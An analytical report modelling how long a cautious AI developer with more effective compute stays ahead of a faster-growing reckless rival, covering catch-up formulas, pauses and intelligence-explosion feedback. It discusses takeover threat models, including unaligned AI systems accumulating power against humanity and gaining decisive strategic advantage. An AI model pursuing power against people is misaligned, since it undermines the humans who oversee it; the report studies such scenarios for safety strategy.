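# How long a cautious AI leader with more resources stays ahead of a faster-growing reckless rival

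## What does it mean to be ahead, and to be growing faster?

Several companies and governments are building increasingly capable artificial intelligence, and they differ in how advanced their systems are and how careful they are. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) described the dilemma this creates for a careful developer. Moving too fast could cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly could let someone less cautious cause one. A head start seems to offer a way to avoid this dilemma, because a careful developer with more computing power and better systems than anyone else can slow down somewhat and still be ahead, at least for a while.

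In this report, the leader is the cautious actor that starts ahead, and the rival is the reckless actor that starts behind but improves faster. Either may be a company, a country or an AI system acting on its own behalf. How long the leader stays ahead is a question about growth, and much of it is arithmetic.

### The dispute

Some people expect the head start to be enough. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that the damage an unaligned agent (one whose goals conflict with what people want) can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's present arsenal might have won it the world two hundred years ago, but today the country is a poor pariah state. As a first approximation, Barak measures intelligence in units of computing power and divides the world's supply among attackers, defenders and people who just want to make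 money. Barak argues that the present balance should survive the arrival of superhuman AI as long as the defenders' share dominates the attackers'. The ratio needed for safety could change, Barak allows, since intelligence may help one side more than the other. In reply to critics, Barak narrowed the claim to cases where safe systems completely dominate unsafe ones, as the United States dominates North Korea but not Russia.

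To say that the cautious leader is ahead is to compare its resources with its rival's at one moment. The usual reply is that a rival free of restraints improves faster, and so must eventually pass the leader. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates this with two investment firms that start with $50 each. One doubles its money every year and the other triples it. The faster firm holds 88% of their combined wealth after five years and 98% after ten, and its share keeps approaching 100%. Giving the slower firm more money at the start would delay this but not prevent it.

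The same essay then gives the standard counter-argument. Suppose humanity keeps 90% of all power and an unaligned AI system gets the other 10%. Humanity can divide its share into nine parts, each as large as the AI's, and have each part copy whatever the AI does. By symmetry, each part should do about as well as the AI, so humanity should keep its 90%. Christiano (2019) proposed this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* as a premise for other arguments, not as an established fact. It can fail if people don't understand what the AI is doing well enough to copy it, or if they understand it but lack the means to carry it out. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its users will also respect their mistakes, which an unaligned competitor can exploit.

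The leader might also be able to copy the winning strategy but refuse to. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) imagines a competitor that cares only about expanding, and burns up each galaxy it reaches to arrive at the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxies for something else would not burn them up, and so might fall behind. On this view, good values can be a competitive disadvantage even after engineers have learned to build AI that reliably follows them.

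The online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects an assumption shared by both sides of the dispute, that a safe leader is possible. It answers no to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* because current techniques do not produce AI that does what its operators intend, whoever they are. If this is right, it hardly matters how long the leader stays ahead.

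If the leader's systems are safe, however, Barak's position and the reply to it are less opposed than they look. A large enough ratio may protect people while it lasts, though a faster rival may still shrink it over time. The phrase "in the end" does not specify when, and a lead that runs out in two years calls for very different plans from one that runs out in fifty. Estimating the date requires assuming a growth rate for each side, and the reckless side may not be faster, since caution does not necessarily slow a developer.

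### Measuring the lead

Comparing two developers requires a common measure. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) traces AI progress to two sources: more computing power and better software. Software includes nearly everything apart from the hardware, such as training algorithms, data and the tools around a model. One can measure its efficiency by how much computing power it needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, OpenAI found that the best image-recognition algorithms of 2017 needed one eighteenth of the computing power needed in 2012 to reach the same performance. A laboratory that kept the same chips for those five years could do eighteen times as much of that work by the end.

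Effective compute, written A, is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The lead ratio, written H, is the leader's A divided by the rival's. If the leader has three times the rival's chips and algorithms three times as efficient, H is 9.

A, the effective compute, is an imperfect measure of capability. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a useful conversation, and Eth and Davidson ask how anyone could quantify that gain. Nine times the effective compute also doesn't make a system nine times better at chemistry or persuasion. A is still useful because hardware and ideas both contribute to it, and because it can keep growing by a steady percentage, unlike a test score with a maximum of 100.

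People more often state a lead as a length of time, but they tend to use the same name for two different numbers. Suppose the rival's A is 1 and the leader's is 9, and the leader's A doubles every year while the rival's triples.

- The forward lag is how long the rival will need to reach the level where the leader stands today. The rival goes from 1 to 3 to 9, so the forward lag is two years.
- The backward lag is how long ago the leader stood where the rival stands today. Halving 9 repeatedly gives 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125 for the past three years, so the leader passed 1 about 3.2 years ago.

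One lead is therefore both two years long and 3.2 years long. The general rule needs the growth rate, written g, which is the proportional rate at which an actor's A is rising now. Doubling in a year corresponds to g = ln 2, about 0.69, and tripling to g = ln 3, about 1.10, where ln is the natural logarithm. When both growth rates are steady,

forward lag = ln H / g of the rival

backward lag = ln H / g of the leader

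With H = 9, ln H is about 2.20, and the two divisions give lags of 2.0 and 3.2 years. The lags are equal only if both sides grow at the same steady rate.

The difference matters because most published gaps between AI developers are backward lags. An analyst notes that a model released this month matches what the best model could do some months ago, and reports that number of months as the gap. If the trailing developer is growing faster, it will need less time than the reported gap to reach the leader's present level.

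After two years the rival in the example reaches the leader's starting level, an A of 9, but the leader has doubled twice by then and stands at 36. The lead ratio has fallen from nine to four. The catch-up time, written T, is the time until the two are equal, and it is longer than the forward lag whenever the leader keeps improving. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) distinguishes a lead in time from a lead in ideas. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to allow world domination.

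### A growth law with three regimes

Doubling every year forever is only one way to grow. AI that helps with AI research might make progress speed up, and a shortage of easy discoveries might make it slow down. A single equation covers all three possibilities:

dA/dt = k · A^(1+β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which effective compute is rising, in units of A per year. Dividing both sides by A turns this speed into the growth rate:

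g = k · A^β

The improvement coefficient, k, is how fast an actor would improve at a given level of capability. It reflects everything about the actor other than its current position, such as the skill of its researchers, its methods, and the tests it is willing to skip. The feedback exponent, β, describes how growth responds to capability. Each side has its own A and k, but they share one β, on the simplifying assumption that they work with the same kind of technology.

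When β is zero, A^β equals 1 at every level of A, so the growth rate is always k and each doubling takes as long as the one before. This is exponential growth. When β is positive, the growth rate rises with capability, and at β = 1/2 each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before. When β is negative, the growth rate falls as capability rises, and at β = −1/2 each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before.

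The sign of β for AI is an empirical question. Eth and Davidson weigh two opposing effects. More capable AI does better AI research, which raises β, while researchers make the easiest improvements first, which lowers it. Based on past efficiency gains and the growth in research effort behind them, they judge that the first effect will probably be larger once AI can do all of the research by itself. Before then, β could well have a different value.

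The equation leaves out two things that can change the race. The first is that k can change. A developer that puts more compute into research will usually get results sooner, and the research elasticity, λ, measures how strongly research speed responds to research compute. At λ = 1/2, four times the compute doubles the speed. The second is diffusion, the progress the rival gets from the leader's work through publication, imitation, training on the leader's outputs, hiring or theft. Each side's growth in the equation depends only on its own A and k, but with diffusion the rival's growth also depends on how far ahead the leader is.

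### Two ways to be faster

"The rival grows faster" can mean that its growth rate g is higher now, or that its coefficient k is higher, so that it would outpace the leader if both were at the same level. The two are equivalent in ordinary exponential growth, which may be why people seldom separate them, but when β is not zero, one can be true without the other.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives an example about national economies rather than AI developers. If American output is eight times British output and both economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight indefinitely. Forethought then puts every country on the same accelerating curve, the growth law with β = 1 and the same k for all. The countries are now equally good at growing in the sense of k, but the larger ones have higher growth rates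 purely because they are larger.

The nine-to-one example shows how far the two meanings can differ. In the table below, the rival starts at A = 1 and the leader at A = 9, and only β changes from row to row. The rival's k is 1.10 and the leader's is 0.69, so the rival is the better improver throughout. Since the square root of 9 is 3, the leader's position triples its growth rate in the first row and cuts it to a third in the last.

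| β | Leader's g now | Rival's g now | Higher growth rate now | Forward lag | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1/2 | 2.08 | 1.10 | leader | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | rival | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |
| −1/2 | 0.23 | 1.10 | rival | 3.6 years | 5.8 years |

In the first row, the rival would beat the leader from equal positions, yet the leader is growing almost twice as fast. The reverse can also happen. If β stays at −1/2 and the rival's k is lowered to 0.35, about half the leader's, the rival's growth rate is 0.35 and the leader's is 0.23. The rival is then the less able developer but grows faster because progress is easier at its level, so anyone comparing only the growth rates would think it was the more able one.

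A short formula captures the relation:

g of the rival / g of the leader = (k of the rival / k of the leader) / H^β

When β = 0, H^β equals 1, so the two ratios are the same. A larger lead lowers the rival's relative growth rate when β is positive and raises it when β is negative.

Both lags measure the time needed to go from A = 1 to A = 9, the forward lag at the rival's pace and the backward lag at the leader's. Under the growth law, that time is a number that depends only on this range and β, divided by the actor's k. The backward lag divided by the forward lag is therefore the rival's k divided by the leader's, about 1.6 in every row of the table. This holds for any β, provided that neither k changes along the way and nothing diffuses from one side to the other. Two developers with very different growth rates can also have equal lags, if they have the same k and β is not zero.

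The reply to Barak does not keep the two meanings separate. Freedom from restraints, such as skipping tests or ignoring rules that bind the leader, is a reason to expect a higher k. The two investment firms, one doubling and the other tripling, differ in g. A higher k by itself implies a higher g only if β is zero or the two sides are already level.

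## How long does a head start last when both sides grow exponentially?

When the feedback exponent β is zero, both sides grow at constant rates, and the catch-up time depends only on today's lead ratio and the two growth rates.

### The catch-up formula

Write g_L for the leader's growth rate and g_R for the rival's. Anything that grows at a steady rate g increases by a factor of e^(g · t) in t years, where e is about 2.718. If the two sides start at A_L and A_R, then after t years

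leader's A = A_L · e^(g_L · t)

rival's A = A_R · e^(g_R · t)

Dividing the leader's line by the rival's gives the lead ratio at that time. Since A_L / A_R is today's ratio, H,

ratio after t years = H · e^(−(g_R − g_L) · t)

The rival draws level when this ratio has fallen to 1. Calling that moment T and rearranging,

H = e^((g_R − g_L) · T)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives ln H = (g_R − g_L) · T, and so

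T = ln H / (g_R − g_L)

In the nine-to-one example, this gives a catch-up time of 5.4 years, against a forward lag of two.

Now suppose the leader has ten times the rival's effective compute and the rival quadruples every year. If the leader triples every year, the difference in rates is ln 4 − ln 3, about 0.288, and

T = 2.303 / 0.288 = 8.0 years

If the leader only doubles, the difference is ln 4 − ln 2, about 0.693, and

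T = 2.303 / 0.693 = 3.3 years

The rival cuts the tripling leader's lead ratio by a quarter each year, from 10 to 7.5 to 5.6. It halves the doubling leader's ratio each year, so that leader is only 25% ahead after three years.

Tripling and quadrupling are realistic annual growth rates. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Spending is only one ingredient of effective compute, and these figures don't show which company is more careful.

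The tripling leader improves more than 6,000-fold before the rival catches it, while the doubling leader improves only tenfold. The eight-year figure therefore assumes that growth stays steady throughout that 6,000-fold improvement. Growth on that scale has happened before, at least in hardware use. The compute used to train leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

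### The size of the lead and the difference in rates

The catch-up time is proportional to the logarithm of the lead ratio, so squaring the ratio only doubles the time. Against a rival that quadruples its resources each year, a leader that triples its own stays ahead for eight years with a tenfold lead and sixteen with a hundredfold lead. To stay ahead one year longer, the leader must start with a third more resources, however large its lead already is. Of the investment firms that double and triple their money each year, the slower one would stay ahead for 5.7 years if it started with ten times as much money, and for 17 years if it started with a thousand times as much.

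A lead's duration is inversely proportional to the difference in growth rates, so a small difference gives a long lead. Suppose the rival grows fourfold a year and the leader grows 3.5-fold instead of threefold. The difference in continuous growth rates falls from 0.288 to 0.134, and a tenfold lead lasts 17 years instead of eight. To stay ahead for 17 years while growing threefold, the leader would have to start with more than 140 times the rival's effective compute. A careful developer may find it easier to reduce how much its precautions slow research than to acquire fourteen times as much effective compute.

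If the rival keeps growing faster than the leader, even by a small fixed margin, it eventually catches up. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes and the rival never catches up. If the leader grows faster, the catch-up time T is negative, so the two curves could only have crossed in the past.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, proves a similar result in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan's capability index rises by a fixed amount each month, as the logarithm of A does under exponential growth. If both programmes continue, a leader that advances more slowly than the rival does through its own research eventually falls behind, although the leader may reach the last milestone in the model first.

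Barak's argument requires safe systems to dominate unsafe ones, so protection could end while the leader is still ahead. If people need the leader to keep at least an s-fold lead, protection lasts for ln(H/s) / (g_R − g_L). With s = 3, for example, the tripling leader's tenfold lead is enough for 4.2 years, about half of the eight years it spends in front.

### Leads stated in months

For a lead stated as a length of time, a second version of the formula is more convenient. Dividing the top and bottom by g_R turns ln H into the forward lag:

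T = forward lag / (1 − g_L/g_R)

The fraction g_L/g_R is the leader's exponential growth rate as a share of the rival's. For a leader that triples each year and a rival that quadruples, it is 0.7925, so the forward lag shrinks by 1 − 0.7925 = 0.2075 years each year. A tenfold lead is a forward lag of 1.66 years, and dividing 1.66 by 0.2075 again gives 8.0 years.

For a forward lag of six months, the catch-up times are as follows.

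| Leader's speed as a share of the rival's | 1 − g_L/g_R | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 60 months |
| 75% | 0.25 | 24 months |
| 50% | 0.50 | 12 months |
| 0% (halted) | 1.00 | 6 months |

The leader's first reductions in speed shorten its lead the most. Slowing from 90% to 75% of the rival's speed ends the lead three years sooner, while going from 50% to a complete halt ends it only six months sooner. If the leader kept to 99% of the rival's speed, the rival would still catch up, but it would take 50 years.

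If the leader halts, it keeps its lead for exactly the forward lag. Gan gets the same answer when the rival does all of its own research. When some of the rival's progress comes from copying, Gan finds that the lead lasts longer, because a halted leader leaves less and less to copy.

The formula needs a forward lag, but most published gaps are backward lags. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes a comparison of closed AI models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026 the best open-weight model had the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. If the developers of open-weight models were improving twice as fast as the developers of closed ones, their forward lag would be only a little over three months, and they would catch up in six to seven months. An analyst who mistook the published gap for a forward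 lag would predict twelve to fourteen months. With steady growth on both sides, this mistake always adds the length of the published gap to the predicted catch-up time.

### A pause and a lasting slowdown

Experts cited by Fortune (2026) warn that a company that slows down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. How much it loses depends heavily on whether the slowdown ends.

A leader moving at 90% of the rival's speed loses a tenth of a month of forward lag each month, while a leader at a standstill loses a whole month. If the leader starts with a six-month forward lag, a three-month pause and 30 months at 90% therefore both leave it with three months. A leader that matches the rival's speed after the pause keeps those three months indefinitely, but one that stays at 90% loses them over the next 30 months.

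The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes both kinds of policy: a pause intended as a stopgap, and lasting limits on how companies use their compute. In one example, companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers one way to estimate the effect of a lasting restriction. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Under the power-law relationship the paper considers, halving the growth rate of research compute eventually halves the growth rate of time horizon. A leader that had been keeping pace with its rival would then progress half as fast as the rival, and would lose a six-month forward lag in a year. This result depends on compute growing more slowly year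 after year.

According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. If the company otherwise moves as fast as its rivals, it loses its place only if the pause lasts longer than they need to reach its current level, and it loses years of work only if the pause lasts years.

The warning is stronger if the rival is already growing faster. Suppose the tripling leader pauses for six months at the start of its eight-year lead. The rival doubles in that time and cuts the lead ratio from 10 to 5. The leader then resumes tripling, and the rival catches it 6.1 years after the pause began instead of 8.0. The pause used up six months of forward lag, which would have lasted 2.4 years if the leader had kept tripling. Subtracting the half-year of the pause itself leaves a loss of 1.9 years.

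All this assumes that the leader resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts this with a model in which a paused lab, once it resumes, catches up to where it would have been anyway, so the pause doesn't set it back permanently. AI Impacts expects a result between the two. It doubts a full recovery because labs learn from each training run how to do the next one, and because better models attract money and researchers and speed up research. Compute that keeps growing during a pause could still help the leader recover some of the lost time.

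A developer might also make up a delay in full, but too late to stay ahead. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures the lead a developer uses up by its longest delay at any milestone, because a rival could overtake it at any level of capability. A developer that falls a year behind schedule and then makes up the time has still used a year of lead. One that starts three months late and otherwise follows its original path reaches every milestone three months late, so it has used three months of lead.

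### Why the date is hard to forecast

The eight-year estimate for the tripling leader depends on a difference in growth rates of 0.288 per year. An error of 0.15 in either direction would put the true difference at 0.138 or 0.438, and the catch-up time at about 17 or 5 years. Such an error is easy to make, since a leader that grows 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold has a growth rate about 0.15 higher. Misjudging the lead ratio by a factor of two changes the catch-up time less. The rival catches up in 5.6 years if the leader is really five times ahead, and in 10.4 years if it is twenty times ahead.

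Even well-studied trends carry errors of this size. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold, or an uncertainty of about 0.2 per year in g. If a forecaster knew both developers' growth rates this well, and the two errors were independent, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 0.29 per year. This is as large as the difference, so the rival could catch up in as little as four years, or never.

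The forecast is unreliable when the two growth rates are close because it divides by the difference between them. Small errors in either rate can then be large relative to that difference. Only errors that affect both rates equally cancel out. For example, if new chips improve more slowly than expected for everyone, both rates may fall by the same amount, leaving the difference unchanged.

Errors of the same size also have unequal effects. An error of 0.15 in one direction shortens the eight-year lead by 2.7 years, and in the other direction lengthens it by 8.7. If both were equally likely, the average lead would be 11 years, so an average can make the leader look safer than the central estimate does. The lower end of the range is easier to estimate. As long as the leader does not go backwards, the rival needs at least the forward lag of 1.66 years to catch up, and that lag does not depend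 on the leader's growth rate.

Forecasts are more useful when the growth rates are far apart. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the annualized revenues of OpenAI, growing about 3.4-fold a year, and Anthropic, growing about tenfold. Revenue is not capability, but the calculation is the same. The difference in rates was about 1.08 per year, nearly four times that in the eight-year example. The confidence interval for Anthropic's growth was eightfold to twelvefold, so the uncertainty was again about 0.2, but this was less than a fifth of the difference. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027.

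Anthropic passed OpenAI earlier than the central estimate but within the interval. Peers reported in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that Anthropic had reached an annualized $30 billion, while OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. The growth rates had not stayed constant. Epoch AI had found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year, which would have moved the crossing to December 2026, but growth then sped up. You and Bye (2026) found in *An update on AI’s most important number* that Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

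An eight-year forecast leaves far more time for such changes. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This means g fell from about 1.8 to 0.9 per year. If only one side's growth rate changed by that much, the change would be about three times the difference in g between the leader, which triples each year, and the rival, which quadruples.

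## What changes when AI progress speeds itself up?

Steady growth is a doubtful assumption for AI, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures on how quickly this has happened. AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. If better AI makes the next improvement come sooner, the growth rate rises with capability, and the feedback exponent β is positive. The side that is ahead then has better research assistants as well as better products.

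### The loop and what works against it

Most estimates of this effect start from the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. For AI software it reads

dS/dt = c · L^p · S^(1−d)

Here S is the level of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent p is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. If p = 0.3, for example, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. The exponent d measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. (Economists usually call it β, which has another meaning here.) Dividing by S gives the growth rate of software, c · L^p / S^d.

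While humans do the research, this rate stays steady only if L^p rises as fast as S^d. Software then doubles p/d times for each doubling of research labour. This ratio is the returns parameter that Eth and Davidson used to judge whether progress would accelerate:

r = p / d

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software twice as good provides twice as much research labour from the same chips, so L is proportional to S and the growth rate is proportional to S^(p−d). If the stock of chips is fixed, effective compute A rises in step with S, which gives the growth law from the first section, with

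β = p − d = p · (1 − 1/r)

β is therefore positive exactly when r is above 1. At r = 2, a doubling of research effort doubles software twice, which provides four times the labour when only twice as much was needed to keep up the pace. At r = 1/2, it provides only about 1.4 times the labour, and progress slows.

### How large are the returns?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what happens after a company builds AI that can do all of its research. They assumed that 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, would replace each human researcher, while the company's number of chips stayed the same. Their results depend mostly on three parameters.

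- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once the new AI is at work. They put it between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. This is far below the 900-fold increase in labour, partly because all those researchers must share the same chips for their experiments.
- The returns parameter r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or about 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches these limits.

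By one estimate, there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one.

Davidson and Houlden reached their median for r through a series of judgments. They began with computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They doubled this to 2.8 because more efficient training also allows more capable models, and raised it to 4 to count improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to try new methods on. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse as software matures. Each step changed r by more than 0.2, the difference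 between their final estimate and the threshold of 1.

Other estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, obtained 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models, while Erdil and colleagues (2024) obtained 0.83 from computer chess. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measured how quickly the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen. That computing power determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support, so its rate of decline is more relevant to the loop. Dividing that rate, 0.92 per year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 per year, gives r = 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

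Tadepalli also argues that r above 1 is not sufficient for an explosion. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and adds a second condition: AI must take over new kinds of research tasks fast enough that the tasks left to humans don't hold up the rest. Recent progress probably meets this condition more comfortably than the first. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion.

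Estimates of r may also be too high because compute was growing quickly during the years they cover. Chan and colleagues note that some gains credited to better software may have depended on more compute. Ho and Whitfill found that allowing for this dependence cuts the estimated returns at AI laboratories about threefold, to below 1. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, earlier studies underestimated how fast software was improving, so an explosion is more likely than they implied, but they also overlooked innovations that only help at larger scale, which makes it less likely.

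All of these estimates concern a future in which AI does the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a rough estimate for the present using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. They found that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate. Even that would be a gain of only about 9% per point. This suggests that β was still negative over that period with compute held fixed, though Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger.

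The sign of β depends only on r, but its size also depends on p. Davidson and Houlden's medians, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, give β = 0.05, and the tops of their ranges give 0.43. Chan and colleagues used 0.39, based on an average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. That value requires p = 1.40, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. With the same r and p = 1, β would be 0.28. The examples below use β = 0.5, a little above all these values, to make the effect easy to see.

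### How growth runs away

Under the growth law, g = k · A^β, so a 1% rise in A raises g by about β percent. Since A rises at the rate g, the growth rate itself rises at the rate β·g:

dg/dt = β · g²

The solution is simplest in terms of 1/g, which falls by β every year:

1/g after t years = 1/g now − β · t

When the right-hand side reaches zero, the growth rate is infinite. This happens at

runaway time = 1 / (β · g)

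where g is today's growth rate. Until then, effective compute follows

A after t years = A now / (1 − β · g · t)^(1/β)

A leader with A = 4 and g = 0.5, for example, initially grows at a rate of about 65% a year. Its 1/g starts at 2 and falls by 0.5 a year, reaching zero after four years. Its effective compute is 7.1 after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three, and it passes every finite level before the fourth year ends.

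An infinite number of doublings can fit into a finite time if each takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a model that Solomonoff proposed in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so doubling the computers' speed also doubles the researchers' speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the total never exceeds four years.

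The runaway time depends only on β and the current growth rate, g. A small developer and a large one that are growing equally fast today will run away on the same day. The choice of units does not matter. Davidson and Houlden count one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, because more efficient training also makes the AI researchers more capable. If we measured progress by training efficiency instead, g would halve and β would double, so β·g would stay the same.

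Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. Continuing the same series puts the runaway at about 19 months, which means infinitely many more doublings would have to happen in the last two months.

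### When the rival can overtake

Suppose a rival starts at A = 1 against the leader's 4, so that the lead ratio H is 4. Setting the two formulas for A equal gives the catch-up time:

T = (H^β − 1) / (β · (H^β · g_R − g_L))

This holds only if the rival's growth rate is already the higher one. Both sides' 1/g falls by the same β each year, so whichever side is growing faster today will always be growing faster, and will run away first. In terms of improvement coefficients, the condition for overtaking is

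k_R / k_L > H^β

With H = 4 and β = 0.5, the rival must be more than twice as good an improver as the leader to catch up. The table shows the lead ratio over time for three rivals facing the same leader, which grows at 0.5 and runs away after four years.

| Rival's g now | Rival's k / leader's k | Lead ratio after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Rival runs away after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
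| 0.60 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.3 years |
| 0.40 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 10 | 5 years |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 25 | 8 years |

The rival growing at 0.6 passes the leader after 2.9 years, when both have reached an A of 49. The exponential formula would have given 13.9 years. The rival growing at 0.4 never passes the leader. It would improve 1.6 times as fast as the leader from the same level, but it starts too far behind for this to close the gap, which widens until the leader's growth runs away in year four.

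Feedback therefore makes a small difference in growth rates matter much more. Suppose precautions permanently cut the leader's growth rate at every level by a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.375. The rival, growing at 0.4, is then slightly faster and passes the leader after 4.7 years. If both rates had stayed constant, this would have taken 55 years. A slowdown of less than 20% would have kept the leader ahead.

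A pause is different because it only delays the leader's runaway by the length of the pause. The leader growing at 0.5 runs away a year before the rival growing at 0.4, so it can pause for less than a year and still run away first. After a year, the two growth rates are equal, at 0.5, and the leader is still 2.6 times ahead. If it waits any longer, the rival will eventually pass it. The rival would need 2.5 years to reach the halted leader's level, so the leader loses its chance to run away first a year and a half before the rival catches up.

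A head start protects the leader more when β is larger. At Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.05, a tenfold lead in software holds off only rivals that are less than 12% better at improving their software. At the top of their ranges, where β is 0.43, a rival would have to be 2.7 times as good to overcome the same lead. A reckless developer could plausibly gain 12% by skipping tests, but a 2.7-fold advantage is much harder to achieve. Accelerating growth is therefore a weak defence for the leader unless β is well above the median estimate.

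### A shrinking lag can hide a widening gap

In the last row of the table, the rival and the leader have the same k. They follow the same curve four years apart, so the forward and backward lags both stay at four years. But the lead ratio climbs from 4 to 25 in three years and to 81 six months later. When the leader runs away, the rival has just reached the level where the leader began.

Ord lists this effect among the dangers of self-improving AI, since a rival only a few months behind could face a much larger gap in capability. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in power. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. During that period,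 research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute. The leader takes about 15 months to get halfway up the model's capability scale and only three to finish, so a laboratory three months behind on the same path would be halfway when the leader finished.

A rival can even narrow the gap in time while falling further behind in capability. For the rival growing at 0.4, the backward lag falls from four years to 2.2 over three years, so an analyst who publishes gaps in months would report that the rival was catching up quickly. Over the same period, the lead ratio rises from 4 to 10, because progress that once took the leader years now takes months.

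If β is small, a sudden jump in k could matter more than gradual acceleration. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings, and by then software is improving only about a sixth faster than when the new AI started work. Nearly all the extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. Before the jump, software doubles about four times a year in their units. If a company automated its research six months before its rival, its software could therefore double about 16 times while the rival's doubled twice, putting it ahead by a factor of about 16,000. A rival that skipped precautions to automate first would get the same advantage, even if it started slightly behind.

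### What the infinity stands for

Ord treats the runaway time, when the equation makes capability infinite, as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must become dominant before then. The growth law can still describe a short period well, and capability can grow enormously in that period.

One thing missing is the time each cycle takes. AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can do any research, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite. Ord expects generation times to fall for a while and then level off. Growth would speed up as AI took over the work, continue as a much faster exponential, and then flatten near some ceiling. Chan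 and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one.

Limited compute may also cap how fast AI software improves. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which researchers and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. Under this formula, with today's compute and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, software would improve only about 30 times as fast as it does now.

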